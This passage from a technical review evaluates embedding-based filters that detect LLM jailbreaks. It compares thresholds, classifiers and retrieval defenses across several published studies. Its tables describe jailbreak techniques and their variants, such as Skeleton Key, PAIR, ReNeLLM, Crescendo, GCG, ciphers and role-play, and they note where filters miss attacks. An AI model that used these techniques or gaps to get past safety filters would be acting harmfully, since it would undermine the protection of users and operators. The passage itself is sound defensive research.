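Adding references can catch more attacks, but each new reference can also match harmless prompts. Suppose each one matches 0.1% of harmless prompts, independently of the others. The chance that a harmless prompt matches none of 100 references is 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905, so the filter blocks about 9.5% of harmless prompts. With 1,000 references, it blocks about 63%. To block only 1% of harmless prompts with 100 references, the operator would have to tighten the threshold until each reference matched only about 0.01% of them.

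Real references are not independent, because many resemble each other. If all 100 were copies of one prompt, they would match the same harmless prompts and the total would stay at 0.1%, but the filter would catch no more harmful prompts than it would with a single reference. The total would be highest, at 10%, if no two references matched the same harmless prompt, so the estimate of 9.5% is close to the worst case.

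Alanova and colleagues measured the effect by running their filter with only part of its collection. The rates below correspond to a similarity threshold of about 0.66. They propose using this single threshold for all languages. The Arabic prompts are machine translations of the English ones.

| Share of references used | English attacks caught | Harmless English blocked | Arabic attacks caught | Harmless Arabic blocked |
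|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 94.8% | 63.2% | 52.0% | 15.6% |
| 50% | 96.4% | 71.0% | 59.5% | 20.3% |
| 75% | 97.1% | 73.7% | 63.1% | 23.1% |
| 100% | 98.1% | 80.1% | 69.9% | 29.0% |

For Arabic, the false-positive rate rose from 15.6% with a quarter of the collection to 29% with all of it. If the four quarters had produced false positives independently, the rate would have reached 49%, so different parts of the collection must often have matched the same harmless prompts. In English, the additional references raised the detection rate by 3.4 percentage points and the false-positive rate by 17.

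The threshold was too loose for English at every size, so these figures don't show that the larger collection is worse. A fair comparison would reset the threshold for each size so that the filter always blocked the same share of harmless prompts, such as 1%, and then count the attacks it caught. If that count rose as references were added, the larger collection would be better.

Relative rules have a version of the same problem. Adding a harmful prototype can reduce a prompt's distance to the nearest harmful prototype but never increase it, so scores can only rise or stay the same. Adding harmless prototypes has the opposite effect. An operator who keeps storing new attacks but no new harmless prompts will gradually shift the filter towards blocking, even if the threshold stays fixed.

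Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, recommend updating the database continuously as people discover new attacks, and adjusting the threshold to the false-positive rate the service can accept. Updates change that rate, so the operator has to measure it again after each substantial one. In the paper's test of such a filter, about 25–30% of attack prompts still succeeded against the larger of the six models tested, all of which had about four billion parameters or fewer. A looser threshold would presumably have stopped more of these attacks, but also blocked more harmless prompts.

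### Stored examples against a trained classifier

An operator with thousands of labeled prompts could use them to train a classifier instead of searching through them. An early comparison of the two approaches, *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (Galinkin and Sablotny, 2025), came out in December 2024. Galinkin and Sablotny collected 1,580 jailbreaks and 15,505 other prompts, and kept a fifth of them for testing. They used four existing encoders without training them further.

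The vector search filter stored embeddings of both jailbreaks and ordinary prompts. It found the 1, 3, 5 or 10 stored prompts nearest to a new one, counted jailbreaks as positive and the rest as negative, and took the mean. Cosine similarity worked much better than straight-line distance. The two measures pick the same neighbors when all embeddings have length 1, so the lengths probably varied in ways that had little to do with whether a prompt was a jailbreak.

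Their best classifier was a random forest. It combines the votes of 100 decision trees, each of which sorts prompts by a series of yes-or-no questions about individual numbers in the embedding. A forest can rely on the few numbers that separate jailbreaks from other prompts, whereas cosine similarity uses them all. These were the best configurations on the test data:

| Method | Encoder | F1 | Harmless prompts blocked | Jailbreaks missed |
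|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Snowflake | 0.833 | 0.9% | 21.9% |
| Neural network | NV-Embed | 0.824 | 2.4% | 13.1% |
| Nearest match | NV-Embed | 0.793 | 3.1% | 12.0% |
| Mean of 10 matches | NV-Embed | 0.754 | 4.1% | 12.6% |

Galinkin and Sablotny conclude that embeddings with a trained classifier beat embeddings with distance alone. The random forest had the highest F1, but it missed nearly twice as many jailbreaks as vector search did. Its F1 was higher because the data contained about ten ordinary prompts for every jailbreak, so the extra false alarms from vector search outnumbered the extra jailbreaks it caught. With equal numbers of ordinary prompts and jailbreaks, the same error rates would give vector search an F1 of 0.92 and the forest 0.87. The forest's advantage would grow if jailbreaks were rarer.

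The forest and the vector search also used different encoders. The neural network and the nearest-match rule shared an encoder, and their results differed only slightly. The network's rate of blocking harmless prompts was 0.8 points lower, and its rate of missing jailbreaks was about 1 point higher. The comparison is therefore evidence that a classifier and a nearest-match search can make different trade-offs, but weaker evidence that either is generally better. It also provides no evidence about encoders trained with a triplet or contrastive loss on harmful prompts.

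Galinkin and Sablotny tested their forests, but not vector search, on data from outside the original dataset. The forest with Snowflake embeddings reached an F1 of 0.96 on JailbreakHub, a collection of prompts from places like Reddit and Discord, but missed 81% of the jailbreaks in ToxicChat, which contains real conversations with a chatbot. JailbreakHub is the easier test because the same research group collected both it and most of the forest's training data.

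NVIDIA, where both researchers worked, released the random forest as a product called *nemoguard-jailbreak-detect*, which its model card describes as ready for commercial use. The model takes an embedding of 768 numbers and returns a verdict with a probability. Because it is a random forest, it doesn't need a database of reference prompts when it runs. The card leaves out the ToxicChat result and reports only an evaluation on JailbreakHub, where the model blocked 0.42% of harmless prompts and missed 4.35% of jailbreaks.

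Those figures exactly match the paper's, but the lists of training data differ. NVIDIA lists AdvBench, WildJailbreak, a smaller public dataset and additional jailbreaks from an automated tool. The paper also lists the smaller dataset and the tool, but its largest source is the collection related to JailbreakHub. If the paper's list is correct, the test may have contained prompts very similar to the training data. That risk is smaller if NVIDIA's list is correct, but it would be strange for a forest trained on different data to produce exactly the same results. Anyone considering the product would do well to test it on their own prompts.

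### What an average of anchors loses

The JBShield study directly tested averaged examples, and they did badly. JBShield uses the internal states of the language model it protects instead of a separate encoder. Zhang and colleagues used 30 harmless prompts, 30 harmful ones and 30 jailbreaks to extract a "harmful" direction, in which harmful prompts differ from harmless ones, and a "jailbreak" direction, in which jailbreaks differ from plain harmful prompts. JBShield flags a new prompt if its difference from the average harmless prompt lines up with the harmful direction and its difference from the average harmful prompt lines up with the jailbreak direction.

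For comparison, they tried a detector that used only a prompt's similarity to the average harmless and average harmful examples, which they call anchors. Over five models and nine kinds of attack, it reached a mean F1 of 0.62, against 0.94 for JBShield. The mean hides large differences between attacks. The table gives averages over the five models for six of them:

| Attack | What it does | Averaged anchors | JBShield |
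|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 | Encodes the request | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Puzzler | Gives indirect clues to the request | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Zulu | Translates the request into Zulu | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| AutoDAN | Wraps the request in an optimized role-play | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| In-the-wild prompts | Jailbreaks that people shared online | 0.19 | 0.89 |
| GCG | Adds an optimized string of odd characters | 0.10 | 0.95 |

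Averaged anchors worked about as well as JBShield on encoded, translated and indirect requests, but almost completely failed on GCG and on ordinary jailbreaks from the internet.

Averaging the harmful anchors can put a harmless prompt closer to the average than the harmful prompts are. Suppose the anchors are role-plays at 0° and ciphers at 90°, in equal numbers. Their average points at 45°, where there are no harmful prompts. Every role-play and every cipher is at a cosine distance of 0.29 from the average, while a harmless prompt at 45° is at distance 0. A filter that kept the individual anchors, or one prototype for each group, would not make this mistake.

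Measuring only how far a prompt is from the average harmless prompt also loses the direction in which it differs. JBShield uses averages too but keeps that direction, so it can distinguish two prompts that are equally far from the average for different reasons.

According to *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), the internal states of jailbreaks tend to lie near those of malicious prompts in a model's early layers and drift towards those of harmless prompts in the deeper layers. Comparing a prompt with averages at a single deep layer can therefore miss a jailbreak that has already drifted. The paper's detector instead ranks stored prompts by their distance from the new prompt at every layer and records the ranks of the nearest malicious and nearest harmless prompts. If the three closest prompts are malicious and the fourth is harmless,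 these ranks are 1 and 4. The detector then tracks how the two ranks change from layer to layer.

Averages may still be good enough when a developer has trained the encoder. Zhang and colleagues used internal states that had not been trained to place harmful prompts close together. If training brings every member of a group within 10° of the average, each member's cosine distance from the average is at most about 0.015, so using the average loses very little. JDPI combines such training with several prototypes per class, and Qiu and Li report accuracy within two percentage points of a classifier's on three benchmarks.

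The comparison was also uneven because JBShield had 30 examples of the attack it was tested on, while the simpler detector's anchors were harmless and plainly harmful prompts. Part of the gap between 0.62 and 0.94 may therefore come from the jailbreak examples rather than from the use of directions. To isolate the effect of averaging, researchers would have to compare one average, several prototypes and individual references using the same examples, trained encoder and false-positive rate.

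## Can a few new examples extend the filter to a new attack without retraining?

A distance filter stores its reference examples separately from its encoder, so an operator can add a reference without training anything. The encoder placed the harmful request in cipher at (0, 5), which was too far from the stored jailbreak at (4, 3) to be blocked with a threshold of 0.1. Suppose a user reports that request and the operator stores it as a second reference. The filter now blocks another harmful request in the same cipher, at (1, 5), because its distance from the new reference is 0.02.

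But suppose someone sends a harmless puzzle in that cipher, and the encoder places it at (−1, 5). This puzzle is also 0.02 from the new reference, so the filter blocks it too. Adding a reference makes the filter block a region, but it doesn't change which prompts the encoder places there. It therefore works only if the encoder already places the new attack away from similar harmless prompts, without having trained on that attack.

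### Adding a concept by name

An early demonstration came from image generation. Some image services block prompts that contain a blacklisted word, and users get around this with synonyms. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) kept a list of harmful concepts, such as "murder", but compared embeddings instead of words. It blocks a prompt whose embedding is close to that of any concept on the list.

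A language model produced the training data. It generated 578 harmful concepts, wrote image prompts around each one, and then rewrote every prompt to remove the harm, so that "a man gets murdered" became "a man gets kissed". This gave about 32,500 unsafe training prompts, each with a safe counterpart.

One harmful word in a long description may barely affect the embedding of the whole prompt. Latent Guard therefore computes a separate embedding of the prompt for each concept, using a method called cross-attention. It gives each word i in the prompt a score sᵢ for its relevance to the concept, and converts the scores into weights with a softmax:

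wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The prompt's embedding is based on the weighted sum of its words' vectors. Suppose that for the concept "murder", the words "a", "man", "gets" and "murdered" score 0, 1, 0 and 4. "Murdered" then has a weight of 0.92, compared with 0.25 in a plain average. The actual layer computes sixteen such sets of weights and combines the results.

Liu and colleagues trained this layer with the supervised contrastive loss. Each anchor is a concept, and its only positive is an unsafe prompt written for it. The negatives are that prompt's safe counterpart and all the other prompts in the batch, safe or unsafe. Training took about half an hour on one graphics card and left the image generator's text encoder unchanged.

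For the main test, they generated 145 more concepts, which they had kept out of training, and gave these to the filter as its list of references. They used three kinds of unsafe prompt. Explicit prompts contain the concept itself, synonym prompts contain another word for it, and adversarial prompts replace it with a string of text fragments chosen by an optimization program. The table gives the ROC-AUC for each kind:

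| Version and concepts | Explicit | Synonym | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard, training concepts | 0.985 | 0.914 | 0.908 |
| Latent Guard, new concepts | 0.944 | 0.913 | 0.915 |
| Without cross-attention, new concepts | 0.947 | 0.896 | 0.866 |
| Without safe prompts in training, new concepts | 0.813 | 0.611 | 0.617 |
| BERTScore (no safety training), new concepts | 0.832 | 0.622 | 0.556 |

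The filter handled synonyms and adversarial strings as well for new concepts as for those in its training data. Cross-attention helped mainly with the adversarial prompts. Training on safe counterparts, which differ from the harmful prompts only in the harmful part, helped much more. Without them, the trained filter did about as well as BERTScore, an existing measure of text similarity that Liu and colleagues used without adapting it. So most of the filter's ability to extend to new concepts came from training on these pairs.

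The number of training concepts mattered less. When Liu and colleagues trained on 75 concepts instead of 578, the ROC-AUC for new concepts fell to 0.884, 0.870 and 0.882.

An ordinary blacklist still did slightly better on explicit prompts for the new concepts, with an accuracy of 0.895 against 0.867 for Latent Guard. On synonyms, Latent Guard reached 0.824, while the blacklist's accuracy was 0.482, no better than guessing. Liu and colleagues recommend using the two together, starting with the blacklist because it takes little compute.

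### What made the new concepts easier

The filter had not trained on the 145 concepts, but Liu and colleagues supplied all of them at test time. The researchers also measured what happened when they supplied only some. These are the accuracies on explicit prompts, half of which were safe:

| Share of the concept list kept | Training concepts | New concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.868 | 0.867 |
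| 50% | 0.861 | 0.809 |
| 25% | 0.849 | 0.740 |
| 10% | 0.810 | 0.620 |

If the threshold stays the same, removing concepts can only make the filter block fewer prompts. The 24.7-point loss on new concepts must then come entirely from missed attacks. Attacks are half of the data, so the detection rate must have fallen by at least 49 points.

Shortening the list reduced accuracy much less for concepts from the training data, and not just because that list is longer. Accuracy was almost the same with a tenth of the training concepts (0.810 with about 58) as with half of the new ones (0.809 with about 72). Training on a subject seems to help the filter recognize it even when the list no longer includes it, while recognizing a new subject depends much more on having its own entry.

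The same pattern appeared on Unsafe Diffusion, a public set of image prompts assembled by other researchers. With all 578 training concepts as references, Latent Guard had an accuracy of 0.794, compared with 0.737 for a plain safe-or-unsafe classifier with the same architecture and training data. But Latent Guard's accuracy fell to 0.600 with half of the concepts and to 0.548 with a tenth. The classifier needs no concept list, so it would have been the better choice in both cases. Latent Guard's accuracy is also somewhat overstated because Liu and colleagues tuned its threshold on this dataset.

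The adversarial results need a different caution. To build these prompts, the researchers replaced the concept with 20 text fragments and adjusted the fragments until the image generator's encoder placed the new prompt where it had placed the original. They excluded the thousand vocabulary entries closest in meaning to the concept, so the strings looked unrelated to it to a reader. But Latent Guard works from the output of that same encoder, so the prompts were still close to the harmful original in the representation that the filter used.

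This is a realistic attack on an image generator, which draws whatever its encoder's output represents, so an attacker who wants a violent picture has to keep that output close to the concept of violence. Latent Guard also did well against three other published attacks, with ROC-AUCs from 0.881 to 0.955, but those attacks also use this type of encoder to search for prompts. Its results are not evidence about jailbreaks for a chat model whose filter uses a separate encoder, because the attacker can then move the prompt away from the references as long as the chat model can still interpret it.

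Adding a reference is also easier for a new subject than for a new technique. An operator who wants to block gambling prompts can add the word "gambling". To block a technique, such as hiding a request in a half-finished computer program, the operator has to add examples, because prompts that use the technique needn't mention it.

### One observed attack and a thousand imitations

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, measured how quickly different filters improve after observing a few examples of a jailbreak technique. They used six techniques and prepared a variant of each, to imitate attackers who adapt a known jailbreak:

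| Technique | Observed version | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A second model rewrites the request until it works | Adds translated words and misspellings |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a table or program to complete | Hides it in a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Tells the model to add a warning instead of refusing | Also demands an opening such as "Understood" |
| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers | Uses more examples |
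| Crescendo | Approaches the request over several messages | Writes the messages in leetspeak or Base64 |
| Cipher | Uses a Caesar cipher or ASCII codes | Uses Morse code |

A handful of examples is very little to train on, so they used a language model to generate more. For each technique, the model attempted 1,000 imitations of the observed jailbreaks, aimed at other harmful requests. All five methods they compared could use these imitations.

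The strongest method was to retrain an existing filter, Llama Guard 2, a language model with 8 billion parameters. After one observed example of each technique, the success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for the same attacks and more than 15 for the variants. The researchers set the filter's threshold so that the share of refused prompts in the training data stayed the same as before.

Another method, called Embedding, is closer to a distance filter. It leaves a small general-purpose encoder unchanged and fits a new logistic regression, a simple weighted formula, to the embeddings of the jailbreaks, their imitations and 6,000 harmless prompts. Like the retrained filter, it improved with more observed examples, but its performance dropped more sharply than the retrained filter's from the original attacks to the variants.

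The imitations helped the retrained filter more than they helped Embedding. With one observed example per technique, they reduced the success rate of the original attacks and variants combined from 12% to about 1.3% against the retrained filter, but only by roughly half against Embedding. Peng and colleagues did not isolate the reason. A likely explanation is that retraining can change how the filter represents a prompt, whereas Embedding can only draw a new boundary through fixed representations. If the encoder places Morse code far from a Caesar cipher, more examples of the Caesar cipher won't bring them closer together.

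Embedding uses logistic regression, which can give more weight to the most useful parts of an embedding, as can the random forest that Galinkin and Sablotny trained. It therefore doesn't test how well comparing prompts with stored references works. A distance filter with the same encoder might do better or worse, but it would also be limited by embeddings that don't change.

Storing the thousand imitations as references would also be risky because some of them turned out harmless. In one case, a request for bomb instructions became a question about making a device to warn a community in an emergency. A classifier trained on thousands of examples can work despite some mistakes like this, but a nearest-reference filter would start blocking ordinary questions about emergency alarms.

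All of these methods also require someone to notice the first attacks, which will already have succeeded by then. Peng and colleagues therefore consider rapid response better suited to misuse that takes many exchanges than to misuse where one harmful answer can do serious damage.

### Five or ten examples of a new conversation attack

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* comes closer to showing how many examples a distance rule needs. It tests two detectors that compare a prompt's distance to harmful examples with its distance to harmless ones. Both use the protected model's internal states, which a small trained network compresses to 256 numbers. The new attack consisted of conversations that begin innocently and become more malicious. The researchers added 0 to 50 of these conversations and tested each version of the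 detectors on 100 others.

Both detectors failed without examples of the new attack. Five to ten examples greatly improved detection, and precision on the original data stayed reliable. This is encouraging for operators, who may have no more than ten examples at first.

It is less clear that stored references alone produced the gain. The researchers describe the new conversations as training samples, and one detector's scoring rule suggests that training on them mattered. This detector normally scores a prompt by its distance to the 50th-nearest harmful example, which makes the score less sensitive to outliers. If ten new examples are added right next to a prompt, the 50th-nearest is the one that used to be 40th, so the score may hardly change. Unless the researchers changed this setting, the improvement must have come largely from retraining the small network, whose loss pulls examples from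 the same dataset together.

The other detector could more plausibly work without retraining. It treats each dataset as a group with its own average and spread, and scores a prompt by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest group. Ten new conversations can form their own group as soon as someone adds them. To handle small groups, the researchers apply a standard correction that pulls the estimated covariance matrix towards an equal spread in every direction.

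The test conversations also came from the same dataset as the examples. Another group of attackers might write in a different style, and five or ten examples might then cover fewer of their conversations.

### Giving the examples to the model

A system can also use distance to find relevant examples and let the protected model decide how to respond. In *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) store harmful requests with safe responses to them. When a prompt arrives, their system finds the four nearest stored requests and places them, with their responses, in front of the prompt for the model to read before it answers. The system uses no threshold and blocks nothing before the model runs.

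Their first experiments tested whether examples of a new attack help at all, a question that also matters for a distance filter. When the models had four examples of the same attack, its average success rate across three models fell below 10%. Examples of a different attack helped much less. Skeleton Key succeeded 53.4% of the time without a defense and 42.5% when the models had examples of ReNeLLM. The rate was similar, 40.6%, with fixed examples of plain harmful requests.

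Chen and colleagues also tested whether the search finds the right examples among many others. They added a few examples of one attack to collections of 500 to 50,000 other harmful requests and checked which attack the four nearest examples belonged to. For ReNeLLM and Skeleton Key, nearly all were of the right type once the collection held 8 to 16 examples of the attack. Accuracy was lower for an attack that translates requests into Marathi, partly because the collection already contained prompts in several languages.

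In the full system, they stored 100 examples of each new attack alongside 50,000 plain harmful requests. These are the average success rates over the three models:

| Attack | No defense | Same fixed examples for every prompt | Retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 13.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Skeleton Key | 53.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| ReNeLLM | 58.3% | 20.3% | 9.7% |

Retrieval helped against all three attacks, but Skeleton Key still worked a fifth of the time. On one model, Qwen, it worked 32.6% of the time. In the earlier test, the search found almost only Skeleton Key examples, so Qwen probably received suitable examples and answered anyway.

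The retrieval result is encouraging for distance filters because it shows that a general-purpose encoder can place prompts that use a new technique near one another. However, finding the nearest stored attack is easier than deciding whether a prompt is an attack. ReNeLLM prompts often ask for help completing Python code. Because the collection contains only harmful requests, a student's request for help with a Python function could also have four ReNeLLM examples as its nearest neighbors. Chen and colleagues' system can still treat the request as harmless because the model reads the question itself, but a distance filter will flag it unless its distance from the stored examples exceeds the threshold.

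One of their checks, the programming test HumanEval, happens to use harmless prompts that resemble an attack: it asks a model to complete Python functions. With retrieved examples, Llama's score fell from 61.6% to 57.3%, while Qwen's rose from 67.1% to 78.7%. That doesn't look like widespread refusal, although the test is small. It also doesn't measure how many of those prompts a distance threshold would block.

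### When to retrain

The operator in the cipher example can test fairly quickly whether adding references is enough. With ten examples of the new attack, they can store nine, check whether the tenth falls within the threshold, and repeat this with each example held out in turn. They should also write harmless prompts in the same form, such as innocent messages in the cipher, and count how many the filter now blocks. If the attacks land close together and the harmless prompts stay outside the threshold, adding references works for the attacks seen so far.

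Ten successes out of ten are still weak evidence. If the ten checks were independent, the true miss rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. With thirty successes out of thirty, the limit is about 10%. The examples may also lack some versions of the attack entirely. If one version accounts for a tenth of the attacks in a family, there is a 35% chance that ten random examples include none of it, and a 4% chance that thirty do. Examples from a single user are worse than random ones because they probably all use the same version.

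If the filter also blocks harmless prompts, adding more harmful references won't fix it. Storing those prompts as harmless references may help if the filter compares a prompt's distance to harmful references with its distance to harmless ones, and if the encoder separates the harmless prompts from the harmful ones at least slightly. If the encoder gives both groups the same representation, as it might for a cipher it can't decode, the operator needs to retrain it or use a different kind of filter.

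Retraining has become much faster. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system at Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, that updates a 1.7-billion-parameter filter. Staff collect at least 30 examples of a new jailbreak technique. A language model works out the rules the technique uses to transform a request, such as the vocabulary and sentence structure of classical Chinese. The system then applies those rules to stored requests from ten categories of harm and to harmless requests to produce about 4,000 training examples.

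Half of these examples are harmless, so the filter learns that classical Chinese is not dangerous in itself. When the new threat is a subject rather than a technique, each harmless example is a close counterpart to the harmful ones. For example, prompts that promote gambling are paired with advice against it. Latent Guard uses similar pairs, but here they are made for the new threat after it appears.

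A new version of the filter takes 16 to 24 hours to produce, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process it replaced. In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. These figures come from the company that sells the filter and rely on its own standard for when an update is ready. Ming and colleagues argue that filters that store past attacks generalize weakly to variants, which is consistent with the drop that Peng and colleagues found for Embedding.

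Adding references is therefore better when the new threat is a subject that a short phrase can name, or when attackers are copying one prompt with small changes. Retraining is better when a technique has many variants, or when its harmless uses look like its harmful ones. An operator can also add references on the day an attack is reported and use them until a retrained filter is ready. If retraining changes the encoder, the operator has to recompute the embeddings for all the stored references and choose the threshold again, because the old distances no longer apply.

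## Does the filter catch attack families for which it holds no examples?

If the operator has no examples of a new attack family, the filter can catch it only through its resemblance to known families. That works if the new prompts share some feature with the known examples and the encoder has learned to group prompts by that feature.

Suppose the training data contain role-plays and direct orders to ignore the rules. In both, the attacker tells the model that its usual limits don't apply. An encoder that has learned to group prompts by that message will probably place an ethical appeal near them, because the attacker is arguing that the limits shouldn't apply in this case. But the encoder may instead have learned role-plays and direct orders as two unrelated patterns. If an ethical appeal fits neither pattern, the encoder could place it anywhere in the embedding space.

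Transfer can also fail if a disguise hides the shared feature or if harmless prompts have it too. The encoder may also have learned to recognize the collections its training prompts came from, rather than anything about attacks. Latent Guard's success with new concepts doesn't rule out these problems, because Liu and colleagues gave the filter the names of those concepts.

### JDPI on familiar data

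The jailbreak detector JDPI, which compares a prompt's distances to harmful and harmless prototypes, relies on contrastive training. Qiu and Li started with all-mpnet-base-v2, a public general-purpose sentence encoder, and trained it on about 16,000 pairs of texts with the CoSENT loss. They used only the labels "harmful" and "harmless", so two harmful texts counted as a match even if they used different techniques, and two harmless texts also counted as a match.

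They trained a separate encoder and built separate prototypes for each of four datasets. For comparison, they also trained a logistic regression classifier on embeddings from the same encoder. These are the accuracies on test data from the dataset that each filter had trained on:

| Dataset | Input | JDPI, original encoder | JDPI, trained encoder | Classifier, trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
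| WildGuardMix | Plain and disguised prompts | 79.3% | 94.1% | 94.4% |
| WildJailbreak | Prompts in the style of jailbreaks | 78.7% | 95.2% | 95.5% |
| BeaverTailsQA | Questions with answers | 71.3% | 80.5% | 82.2% |
| TomGibbs | Prompts that include word-substitution ciphers | 71.8% | 89.7% | 95.3% |

Training the encoder raised JDPI's accuracy by 9.1 to 18.0 points. The classifier gained less, 3.8 to 12.6 points, so the distance rule depends more on having a suitable encoder. On the first two datasets, JDPI came within 0.3 points of the classifier and needed about 66% to 75% fewer labeled examples, because the classifier had its own training set. On TomGibbs, both blocked about 11% of harmless prompts, but JDPI missed 9.9% of attacks and the classifier missed 1.2%.

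Qiu and Li also tried to separate different kinds of harmful prompt. They sorted the harmful embeddings into clusters, treated each cluster as a class, and trained the encoder for up to five more rounds. This made the harmful clusters more distinct from one another but made harmful prompts less distinct from harmless ones. JDPI's ROC-AUC fell from 0.986 to 0.961 on WildGuardMix and from 0.877 to 0.833 on BeaverTailsQA. An algorithm chose these clusters, so they may not match attack families, but training with family labels would push harmful prompts apart in the same way.

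TomGibbs also contains conversations, so Qiu and Li could test the filters in conditions closer to real use. They ran the filters after every user message and counted a conversation as blocked if any check flagged it. The classifier blocked every conversation, including the harmless ones. When JDPI received the whole history at each check, it missed 4.2% of the attacks and blocked 22.0% of the harmless conversations. It blocked none of the ordinary harmless conversations but 45% of the harmless ones that used alarming words.

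JDPI's advantage in this test is fragile. Before the extra training rounds, it also blocked every conversation, and after the fourth round the classifier was more accurate, at 87.6% against JDPI's 83.5%. Both filters used thresholds that Qiu and Li had chosen for complete prompts, which did not work reliably on partial conversations.

### From one dataset to another

Qiu and Li then tested each filter on the three datasets it had not trained on, without changing its encoder, prototypes or threshold. The table shows JDPI's accuracy in percent, with the classifier's in brackets:

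| Trained on | WildGuardMix | WildJailbreak | BeaverTailsQA | TomGibbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | – | 92.0 (92.5) | 68.5 (68.3) | 77.5 (77.6) |
| WildJailbreak | 90.9 (90.6) | – | 61.1 (58.3) | 74.0 (72.9) |
| BeaverTailsQA | 73.3 (74.3) | 63.7 (68.4) | – | 70.4 (66.6) |
| TomGibbs | 66.9 (57.3) | 61.3 (59.7) | 63.5 (57.8) | – |

JDPI was more accurate than the classifier in eight of the twelve transfers, and 1.59 points more accurate on average. The two results above 90% are less reliable because WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak share some prompts, so each filter had trained on part of its test data. In the other ten transfers, JDPI averaged 68.0% and the classifier 66.1%. A filter that blocked everything would have averaged 56.6%, since more than half of the test inputs are harmful.

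Most of JDPI's lead comes from the filters trained on TomGibbs, the smallest dataset. JDPI was 5.7 points ahead on average in those three transfers and only 0.2 points ahead in the other nine.

Averaged over the twelve transfers, JDPI blocked fewer harmless inputs than the classifier (32.63% against 47.31%) but missed more harmful ones (26.05% against 16.74%). Nearly three quarters of the difference in false positives comes from the transfers that start from TomGibbs. The classifier trained on that dataset blocked between 72% and 91% of harmless inputs from the other datasets, while JDPI blocked between 35% and 42%.

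ROC-AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, was almost the same for both methods, at 0.769 for JDPI and 0.764 for the classifier. JDPI was therefore barely better at ranking unfamiliar inputs, and its higher accuracy came mainly from where its threshold happened to fall on the new data. The higher accuracy still matters, because an operator has to choose a threshold before the new data arrive. But few services could accept a filter that blocks a third of harmless inputs and misses a quarter of harmful ones.

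### A new dataset is not a new family

A filter can do well on a new dataset because the dataset uses techniques that already appear in the filter's examples. WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak both include artificial jailbreaks built with tactics that researchers collected from real users. Even if the prompts they share were removed, a filter trained on one would have an advantage on the other.

A filter can also do badly for reasons unrelated to attack techniques. BeaverTailsQA labels a question and its answer together, so the same question can be safe with one answer and unsafe with another. Training only on prompts gives a filter no examples of what makes an answer unsafe.

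TomGibbs comes closer to testing an unfamiliar technique because its attacks use word-substitution ciphers. JDPI trained on WildGuardMix caught 88.7% of them, but it also blocked 42.1% of the harmless prompts in TomGibbs. It may have detected something specific to the attacks, or it may have responded to features common to the whole dataset. Qiu and Li did not hold out one attack family from training and then test on it, so their results can't separate the effect of a new technique from the effect of a new dataset.

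On familiar data, JDPI's ROC-AUC was between 0.173 and 0.310 higher than that of Llama Guard 3, Meta's 8-billion-parameter safety classifier. But JDPI had used between 1,488 and 15,846 labeled examples from each dataset, while Llama Guard 3 ran as released. A fairer comparison uses versions of JDPI that had trained on a different dataset. In the ten transfers without shared prompts, JDPI had the higher ROC-AUC in six and Llama Guard 3 in four, and JDPI's average lead fell from 0.26 to 0.04.

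### Removing one attack type at a time

Hawkins and colleagues did run held-out family tests, though with their BERT classifier rather than a distance filter. These are the results for the five types with enough examples, next to the result for known types:

| Type in the test data | What the prompt does | Attacks missed | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known types, mixed | Various | 1.7% | 0.997 |
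| Character role-play, held out | Gives the model a part to play | 4% | 0.99 |
| Superior model, held out | Tells the model to act as a more powerful one | 0% | 1.00 |
| Sudo mode, held out | Claims to unlock unregulated output | 0% | 1.00 |
| Simulated jailbreaking, held out | Asks the model to act as if jailbroken | 4% | 0.99 |
| Ethical appeal, held out | Gives a moral reason to break the rules | 8% | 0.99 |

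When an attack type was held out of training, the classifier missed 3.2% of those attacks on average, about twice its miss rate on known types. Role-play was the most common type, so removing it left the classifier with the least training data. The classifier still caught 96% of role-plays, but related types, such as prompts that set up a game, remained in the training data. Ethical appeal was the only type with no related types in the training data, and the classifier caught 92% of those prompts. This is some evidence that even quite different jailbreak types share features that a trained network can use.

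The miss rate for ethical appeals is uncertain. Hawkins and colleagues labeled only ten such prompts by hand and relied on other classifiers to find more, so a few prompts could change the rate noticeably. The figure for known types is an average over 30 training runs, but the paper gives no measure of how much the held-out figures vary.

All five tests also drew on almost the same source of data. About 95% of the jailbreaks came from one collection, which also supplied the harmless prompts listed for training, so the classifier was tested on new types of attack written in a familiar style. Qiu and Li's transfer tests changed the dataset but did not control for attack technique. A real attack could differ from the training data in both technique and style, and neither set of results reliably shows whether the classifier would catch it.

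It is also unclear how a distance filter would have done in Hawkins and colleagues' held-out tests, because they ran those only with a BERT model trained for the task, whose decision boundary doesn't have to follow distance to any example. On known types, the trained model missed 1.7% of attacks, but a logistic regression on BERT's original embeddings missed 18.9%. Like JDPI's gains from training, this suggests that an unadapted encoder is a weak basis for a filter.

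A bachelor's thesis at BRAC University, *Zero-shot detection of jailbreaking attempts in LLMs* (2025), reports lower accuracy on unfamiliar attacks that had already worked against recent models, including Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Accuracy was 62.22% for a baseline classifier and 73.33% with training data that included hard negatives, which are safe prompts written in the structure and tone of attacks. This fits the idea that hard negatives help a detector learn something more general than style. But the two percentages match 28 and 33 correct answers out of 45, so the improvement may amount to only five prompts.

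### Leaving out a whole dataset

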